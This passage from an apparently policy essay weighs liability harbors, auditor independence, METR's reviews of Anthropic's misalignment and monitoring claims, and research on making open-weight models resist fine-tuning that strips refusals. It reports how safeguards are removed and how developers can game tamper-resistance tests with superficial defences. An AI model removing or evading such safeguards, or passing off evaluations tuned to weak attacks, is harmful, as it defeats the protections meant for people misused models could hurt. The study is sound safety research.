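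Becker and Milbourn looked more directly at competition in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's rose and predicted bond defaults less accurately. This raises a concern about Ball's proposal, in which private certifiers compete for developers. Ball would have the government revoke the license of a certifier that behaved badly enough, a threat the rating agencies hardly faced. Without a threat of that kind, competition between certifiers seems likely to lower standards.

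In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would assign a rating agency to do the first rating of many complex securities. The final law told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never created the system. A reform that works in an experiment can still fail politically when the companies involved prefer to choose who checks them.

### What would keep a certifier honest

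Assignment, payment, repeat checks and penalties work better together, as a calculation shows. Suppose a certifier earns $300,000 a year in profit from one developer and hopes to keep the account for five years, for a total of $1.5 million. If it expects an 80 percent chance of losing the account after failing the developer's model, an honest failing grade costs it $1.2 million on average.

If a regulator repeats one test in twenty and always detects a false pass when it does, the penalty must exceed $24 million to make lying unprofitable. If it repeats one test in four, the penalty need only exceed $4.8 million. Losing its license might cost a certifier with ten such clients $15 million, which is enough to deter it at the higher rate of checking but not at the lower one.

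If the government assigns the certifier at random and pays it from a pool, the certifier loses no business by failing a developer. Even a modest penalty should then deter it from passing a developer that should fail, unless the developer offers a bribe or a job. Without random assignment, the regulator has to check certifiers frequently and be willing to impose severe penalties, even on a certifier that covers other developers.

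California's new law only partly addresses the payment problem. The company being assessed may pay its certifier at market rates, but neither payment nor the amount may depend on the result. In the example, the certifier's $300,000 doesn't depend on this year's result either. The pressure comes from the next four years of business, which the rule doesn't cover. A companion law signed the same day, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with independence standards, according to CIO Dive, but the developer still chooses which registered auditor to hire.

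Random assignment would be harder for AI than for factories. Fathom's handful of qualified organizations may specialize in different dangers, and a developer could reasonably object to giving confidential information to one chosen at random. Assignment could still work among three or four vetted bodies if each developer were allowed one objection for good cause. Pooled payment faces fewer practical obstacles. According to the Assembly Committee, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding in a June 2026 policy framework so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer.

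Open-weight models make the repeat checks easier. A second team can download the weights and rerun the certifier's hacking test without the developer's permission or knowledge. If the certifier has kept the test tasks secret, it can share them with the second team in confidence. For a closed model, the second team needs access from the developer, which then knows that a check is under way. The second team would still have to use the same tools, budget and number of attempts as the certifier. Otherwise a penalty for inaccuracy would punish certifiers for honest differences in elicitation.

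### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois has made audits compulsory without offering developers any protection from lawsuits. SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed in July 2026, applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law.

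According to the Assembly Committee, the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The lead auditor must sign a report describing any material departures from the law's requirements, the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the auditors. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the report, but the public gets only a high-level summary.

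These terms would catch some of the failures that an unaudited document allows. If a company promised two weeks of outside testing and allowed three days, the auditor should find out and would have to report it. The terms would be less effective against vague promises. The developer writes the framework, so a company that had promised only that it "may apply additional safeguards" could pass an audit after applying none. Each developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial. Disclosing a conflict of interest is useful to the attorney general, but the auditor would still want to be hired again the next year.

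The law does not cover open-weight developers below the revenue threshold, so a university group or a startup could publish a dangerous model without ever being audited.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's report

Several companies have voluntarily let outsiders examine their safety work, and these reviews show what access can add to a published document. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that gave OpenAI feedback on gpt-oss, has reviewed a series of Anthropic's reports on risks from its models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, Anthropic let the evaluator read five passages removed from the report's public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

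In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

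The unredacted text included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the published report could not have learned this. This is good evidence for requiring an auditor to see the full text. It also counts against the Illinois harbor bill, SB 3444, which let developers redact their documents without showing anyone the original.

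METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback, none of which altered its conclusions. A client's power to suppress a bad report weakens the auditor's position even if the client never uses it, because readers cannot know whether other reviews went unpublished.

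The terms improved within weeks. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. METR saw the full report and extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether it mattered to METR's findings. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the July models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

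Neither review is easy to reduce to a pass or a fail. Anthropic would have passed in October if a harbor had required an auditor to agree that the risk was low, but it would probably have failed if the auditor had to find the company's evidence adequate. The second requirement is better for a harbor because it rewards the developer for showing that it was careful. The first also protects a developer whose model is merely too weak to do much damage, and it could continue to do so after others find ways to make the model stronger.

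### Is METR independent enough?

Critics doubt that this kind of review can restrain a company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

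The October review is some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, since METR published conclusions that a captured reviewer would have wanted to soften. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture as an evaluator, which raises the more familiar problem of money. Accenture is a consulting firm with which Anthropic announced a large commercial partnership in December 2025. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally, but Anthropic shouldn't be the one to decide whether a partner of that size is independent.

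A more basic objection is that auditors may have little to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of verification and auditing assumes more science than exists, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and companies seldom make standardized claims that an auditor could check. Even an honest, well-paid and randomly assigned auditor would have to rely on judgment. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, had a legal limit and a measuring instrument, and their main failing was that they didn't report what the instrument showed.

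This objection is weaker when auditors answer narrower questions. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the hacking test it described, with the stated tools and number of attempts, and whether it published all the results. Those facts would have helped in the warehouse case. An auditor could certify them today and leave a jury to decide whether the test was good enough.

### Do audits need a harbor as their reward?

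Audits of the largest developers do not appear to depend on offering a legal shield. Illinois requires audits and gives developers nothing in return. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies took part without getting a legal shield for it. Companies that signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

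Supporters of harbors can point out that audit mandates have often failed to become law. Legislators removed audit requirements from several California bills, including the one that became the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier models. Newsom vetoed another bill that had once contained one. As of July 2026, California had not enacted an audit requirement for AI. Four trade associations opposed one auditing bill partly because, they said, the industry of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". A harbor might create that industry by giving developers a reason to pay for audits.

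A voluntary pledge is also easy to abandon, and a federal law could cancel the state mandates. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have preempted so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. If Congress replaced Illinois's audits with something weaker, developers would have captured the rules by moving them to a friendlier legislature. But preemption doesn't always weaken the rules. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would make large developers hire a licensed auditor twice a year and give the auditor unredacted records.

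Making protection depend on the audit would also put more pressure on the auditor. METR's criticism in October caused Anthropic some embarrassment, but under a harbor like Ohio's, a developer refused certification could lose its defense against every injury the model caused. In the earlier example, a developer with a liability strength of 0.25 stood to save $2.5 million in expected damages by qualifying. It could spend much of that on finding a lenient certifier or lobbying for a lenient standard. A legislature that offers a larger reward therefore has to do more to protect the auditor from developers seeking it.

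The case for some reward is stronger for developers that no mandate covers, such as a startup or university group that publishes open weights. California's rule that an audit is relevant evidence may already be enough of a reward for some of them. The Business Software Alliance complained that the rule would push companies to buy audits defensively, which is the effect its supporters would want. Nobody can yet test whether the rule has this effect, because the agency has until 2028 to write the criteria for certifiers.

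If evidence alone attracted too few developers, a legislature could offer a presumption of due care to those that accepted an assigned auditor paid from a pool. The presumption would cover only the facts the auditor had checked. The warehouse owner would have to accept that the March tests took place as described, but could still argue that they were too shallow to justify releasing the model.

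## Whether a harbor removes the reason to make open models tamper-resistant

Auditors can check only the precautions named in a harbor's conditions, which seldom include tamper resistance. Illinois's SB 3444, for example, called for developers to describe their safeguards and explain how they assess them. A developer could meet that condition even if an outsider could remove every safeguard from its model in minutes, which MacCarthy notes is sometimes possible.

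Critics expect harbors to discourage tamper resistance in particular. It costs a developer money and can make its model less useful, and most of the people it protects are strangers like the warehouse owner rather than customers. If a harbor blocks those strangers' lawsuits, the developer has less reason to pay for tamper resistance.

The protected developer in the worked example followed this logic and dropped the unlisted safeguard. But a harbor can only weaken an incentive that already exists, and it isn't obvious that fear of lawsuits leads any developer to invest in tamper resistance today.

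### What developers do without a harbor

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organization. None of the developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after tampering. Six developers mentioned keeping harmful material out of the training data, but two of them wrote no more than three sentences about it.

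A developer may have done more than it wrote down, but a company with a durable safeguard would have good reason to advertise it. Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have limited incentives to research and build robust safeguards for open models, and these companies had no harbor protecting them. This matches the worked example when liability strength (L) is below one third, where the developer skips the safeguard with or without a harbor.

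Critics can answer that liability for open models has hardly begun. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving software away brings no automatic immunity, and that the belief that it does draws on a discredited theory that charities cannot be sued. Ball, who favors a harbor, agrees in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability applies by default unless a law displaces it. A plaintiff could also cite Hand's tugboat decision, since tamper resistance is now about as common among open models as radio receivers were among tugs in 1928. If a cheap and effective method appears, a jury might decide that a careful developer would have used it. A harbor passed before then could stop courts from ever considering the question, so its main harm may be to keep an incentive from developing.

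Liability can also work against tamper resistance. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating poorly understood risks, which would include how quickly a team could strip a model's safeguards. A harbor might make a company more willing to test this, but less willing to spend money fixing the weaknesses it found.

### Reputation, customers and regulators

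Some developers have taken steps that liability doesn't easily explain. When the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-4.5 in 2025, it reported none of the safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for. By November 2026, it had helped write guidelines with Concordia AI, a safety organization, titled *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines call for developers to treat tests of a deliberately modified model as a necessary step before open release. They also report that Z.AI let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. American tort law is unlikely to have motivated a Chinese company to do this, and reputation or government pressure seems more plausible.

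Thinking Machines, an American developer, makes similar commitments in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, on the grounds that open models carry real risks of misuse and nobody can reverse a release. It promises robust testing and staged releases. It also says it is researching whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence, though promising research is much easier than producing a finished safeguard.

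Customer demand could both discourage and encourage developers to make models tamper-resistant. Thinking Machines is concentrating on customization and lets customers retrain its Inkling model through its own service, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A business that wants a model it can change has little reason to pay for one that resists change. But the same business would be unhappy if training the model on its own documents accidentally removed the safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that safeguards added late in development quickly stopped working when models were trained further on harmless encyclopedia text. Customers might therefore pay for safeguards that survive ordinary retraining, which is a much lower standard than surviving a determined attacker.

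European regulators apply some pressure through the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, which calls for adversarial testing and incident reports from developers of the riskiest open models. In the United States, the federal government's voluntary review apparently doesn't cover open models.

Governments, universities and charities provide most of the money for the recent research. Deep Ignorance came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated chips, and the tampering experiments ran on a publicly funded British supercomputer. TamperBench, a set of tests for tamper resistance, came mainly from universities and the nonprofit FAR.AI. The Center for AI Safety provided computing power for it, and its funders included Canadian and German public bodies and the philanthropy Coefficient Giving. Of two more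 studies from autumn 2026, one came from EPFL, a Swiss university, and the other from a group that included the UK institute and Oxford.

A liability harbor would not directly affect this tamper-resistance research, because its funders aren't worried about being sued over a model. It could affect whether developers use the results. A government laboratory can show that a method works on a small experimental model, but only the company training a popular model can build the method into it.

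### Safeguards that developers add after training

A developer usually trains a model on a huge body of text and then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. The refusal training changes the model's behavior more than its knowledge, so a little further training can undo it. One way to make the refusals last is to simulate removal attempts during training and adjust the weights until those attempts fail.

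In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues published a prominent method of this kind, called TAR. Later that year Qi and colleagues showed that a test can easily overstate a safeguard's durability, because a safeguard that withstands one form of tampering may fail when the tester changes the settings or the method. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, citing findings by Qi's team and others that it resisted further training poorly and made models less fluent and less capable.

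Tamper-resistance defenses have repeatedly done worse in other researchers' tests than their inventors claimed. Casper and colleagues note that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers try to break the defenses, the best withstand only several hundred training steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, made the most systematic comparison so far. They subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of tampering and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering method to find the most damaging one. They scored the models from 0 to 1 on how fully they complied with harmful requests. They counted only tampered versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general knowledge test, to ensure the models were still useful to an attacker.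 Every model reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering, including five that other researchers had specially hardened.

TAR reduced the worst score of one Llama model by 0.12, but the hardened model's general knowledge score was only about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary version. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from answers in the wrong format. A developer would be reluctant to sell such a model even if the law rewarded doing so. In early experiments, two much larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, were just as easy to tamper with.

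If these were the only methods available, the objection to harbors would matter little in practice, because a developer gives up very little safety when it leaves out a safeguard that doesn't work.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The other main approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. In the stricter version, they discarded every document with at least two such terms, about 8 percent of the main collection. In the other version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data.

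The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions related to biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of material the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as the best later-stage safeguards in the study. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

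Filtering has other drawbacks. Many of the discarded documents were harmless, and a company selling to biologists may want its model trained on them. The developer also has to decide on the filter before the main training run, so a legislature can't expect anyone to add it to a finished model.

The filtered models could still answer the dangerous questions when given a text containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. Adding a later-stage safeguard helped, but no combination resisted both further training and supplied texts. Filtering also seems to work for specialized knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse.

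Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that ten thousand steps of training on O'Brien's models would cost less than $100 in computing. They assume that the attacker already has suitable data, which may be the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues say that the material they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and suggest that collecting really dangerous material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

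Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data left out of training are easy to get. They trained protein models, a type of model biologists use to predict how mutations affect a virus, without viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. The effect grew with model size, and so did the cost of undoing it. But even for the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, restoring the lost performance with sequences from a public database cost only $47 to $79 in computing.

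The value of filtering therefore depends heavily on how scarce the filtered material is. Filtering does less to protect the warehouse owner, because material about hacking is plentiful and the skills overlap with ordinary programming and network defense. Casper and colleagues list such abilities as an open problem for filtering. The objection is stronger for biological weapons, where filtering works better and the damage could be far greater.

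The newest method adds active suppression to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most heavily medical fifth of the training text, then periodically used some of the removed documents to train the model not to predict medical text correctly. They measured how much more training each model needed to match an unfiltered model on medical articles.

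| Safeguard on a model with about 1 billion parameters | Further training needed to match an unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing the knowledge after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual words and phrases | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the knowledge during training | 2.09 million tokens |

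Suppression during training raised the requirement about twentyfold over filtering alone, with almost no loss of general performance, though the model did get somewhat worse at biology. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model tested, so it may be larger in commercial models. But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's original training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, are more optimistic about expense. They think a developer could restore the knowledge that filtering removed fairly efficiently, while doing so would still be quite expensive for an adversary. If they are right, a company could sell a fuller version to trusted customers and so lose less by filtering the public one.

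Even a small obstacle stops some people. Bengio and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else. A safeguard that stops 99 out of 100 attackers may therefore achieve little if the remaining one shares the altered copy.

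### Making tamper resistance a condition

Supporters of harbors can reply that tamper resistance should be added to the conditions. In the worked example, the looser harbor required only a $1 million test. If a stricter one also required the $1 million tamper-resistance safeguard, developers would join only if L were above 0.2, but those that joined would take both precautions, and the risk of disaster would fall to 0.5 percent.

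| Liability strength (L) | Risk without a harbor | Risk if the harbor requires only the test | Risk if it requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% | 0.8% | 1% |
| 0.2 to one third | 1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| One third to one half | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Above one half | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The stricter harbor does worse than the looser one only when L is between 0.1 and 0.2. Developers in that range won't pay $2 million to qualify for the stricter harbor, so the risk stays at 1 percent. Under the looser harbor, they would have paid for the test, which reduces the risk to 0.8 percent. This weakness matters for open-weight models because L is probably low when strangers misuse them.

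A legislature could try to attract these developers by adding a second tier that halves liability for running the test alone. A developer at L = 0.18 would then run the test. But a developer at L = 0.22, which would otherwise have bought both precautions for full protection, would now find it cheaper to run only the test, and its risk would rise from 0.5 to 0.8 percent. The second tier reduces risk when L is between about 0.17 and 0.2 and increases it when L is between 0.2 and 0.25.

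Like the looser harbor, the stricter one can make victims safer but leave them worse off financially. At L = 0.4, it raises their expected uncompensated losses from $4.2 million to $5 million.

### Nobody agrees how to measure durability

The table assumes that the safeguard works as promised. A statute would have to define how durable a safeguard must be, but researchers haven't agreed on a unit for measuring durability. Casper and colleagues mention tokens, steps, computing power and effort. They wrote that inventors claim resistance to tens of thousands of training examples, but Hossain and colleagues repeat the claim as tens of thousands of steps. A model can learn from many examples in one step. At 16 examples per step, the number O'Brien and colleagues used, 10,000 examples would take only 625 steps.

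Results from different studies are hard to compare. O'Brien's filtered models resisted training on about 300 million tokens, whereas the filtered model in the DETER experiment caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 100,000 tokens. The studies differed in subject, model size and definition of success, so a judge could not tell from these numbers which model was better protected.

A developer could take advantage of this. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defense called Booster against a deliberately weakened form of tampering. On one model from Alibaba's Qwen family, it cut the harmful compliance score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07, which would impress a certifier. Under full-strength tampering, every model defended this way scored at least 0.82. The researchers were exploring what their tools could do, but a company seeking legal protection could choose the weaker test on purpose.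 Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards.

If that happens, the stricter harbor loses its advantage. Suppose developers spend $1 million on a safeguard that passes the test but prevents nothing. They still join the harbor when L is above 0.2, but the risk is then 0.8 percent, which is higher than with no harbor whenever L exceeds one third.

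A certifier could instead report durability as the amount an independent team had to spend on computing, data and labor to restore the dangerous ability. Judges understand prices, and the team could keep its methods secret. Choosing the minimum is difficult, however. Perhaps no open-weight developer could qualify today if a harbor required a safeguard that cost $1 million to undo, while a $100 minimum would add very little safety. An amount in between might make sense for biological knowledge, where data are scarce, but the figure would rest largely on a guess about what the data cost.

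To avoid measuring durability, a legislature could require the developer to filter its training data and have an auditor with access to the data confirm what the filter removed. But filters vary in quality, and Casper and colleagues cite the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss as an ineffective one. The condition would therefore still need at least a rough test of the result, using the shared tools that researchers are now building. TamperBench is one candidate, though its published results concern refusals and mostly cover models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

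### A duty to plan for modification

A more flexible alternative would protect a developer only if it took reasonable steps against foreseeable modification. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, argue that responsible developers should build safeguards that withstand foreseeable accidents and adversarial pressure as well as normal use. A legislature could make this a legal duty.

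*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) objects that developers cannot feasibly be made to prevent people from modifying a model they run on their own machines. This is right about prevention, but a duty to take reasonable steps is less demanding. The warehouse developer could satisfy it by trying to remove its own safeguards before release, taking the result into account, and using whatever protective methods were affordable and effective at the time. The duty would become stricter as methods improved, without any change to the statute.

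The drawback is that somebody has to decide what was reasonable. If a jury decides, the developer loses much of the certainty a harbor is supposed to provide. A certifier who decides before release would preserve that certainty but face the same measurement problem. The duty would still be useful in clear cases. A developer that never examined what its model could do without safeguards would have trouble calling that reasonable, since people have already published thousands of open models with their safeguards disabled.

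### Leaving removed safeguards outside the harbor

The legislature could also exclude from the harbor any harm that someone causes after removing the model's safeguards. Ordinary law would apply to those cases, so the warehouse owner could sue the developer for negligence, and the developer would keep whatever reason it now has to make the safeguards last.

Suppose that $6 million of the $10 million in expected harm comes from people who remove the safeguards. Tamper resistance prevents half of that, and the required test reduces only the other $4 million. The developer joins the harbor if L is above 0.25, because the test then costs less than the liability the developer avoids by joining. It also adds tamper resistance if L is above one third, just as it would with no harbor. The risk is 0.8 percent when L is between 0.25 and one third, and 0.5 percent when L is higher. An advantage over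 the stricter condition is that no official has to measure durability in advance.

But the exclusion preserves only the incentive that ordinary liability provides, and that incentive may be very weak for open models. The exclusion could also leave the harbor covering very little, because many of the worst misuses of an open model would involve removing its safeguards. A developer might then reasonably decide that the remaining protection wasn't worth the cost of the test.

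If a harbor excludes only harm that follows the removal of safeguards, it could reward a careless developer for releasing a model with none. There would be no safeguards to remove, so the harbor would cover all the resulting harm. To prevent this, the law would have to require some safeguards, or exclude any harm that a reasonably safeguarded model would have refused to assist.

Proof is also difficult because the warehouse attacker and the altered copy are both missing. A court could have the owner's expert ask the published model for help with a similar break-in. If the model refused, the court could presume that the attacker had removed or evaded the safeguards, unless the developer showed otherwise. The exclusion should also cover evasion through clever prompts, so that the parties don't have to argue at trial over which method the attacker used.

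European law puts more emphasis on whoever changes the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) says that under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, businesses that deploy modified models bear product liability for them. The AI Act's code of practice also treats a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk as the provider of the new version. These rules make sense when the modifier is an identifiable business, such as a hospital supplier that retrains a model and sells it, but they are little use against an anonymous attacker. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible for harmful modifications. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that the maker, the cloud provider, the company that customized the model and the user might all share responsibility, and that open models make it harder to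 divide.

If American lawmakers copied the European approach, they would need to decide whether the original developer stays liable alongside the modifier. A developer released from liability whenever someone else changes its model would have a reason to prefer safeguards that are easy to remove. In a statement to the Senate, Mackenzie Arnold similarly warned that penalizing companies for leaked model weights, without restricting the publication of weights, could encourage them to publish the weights to avoid liability.
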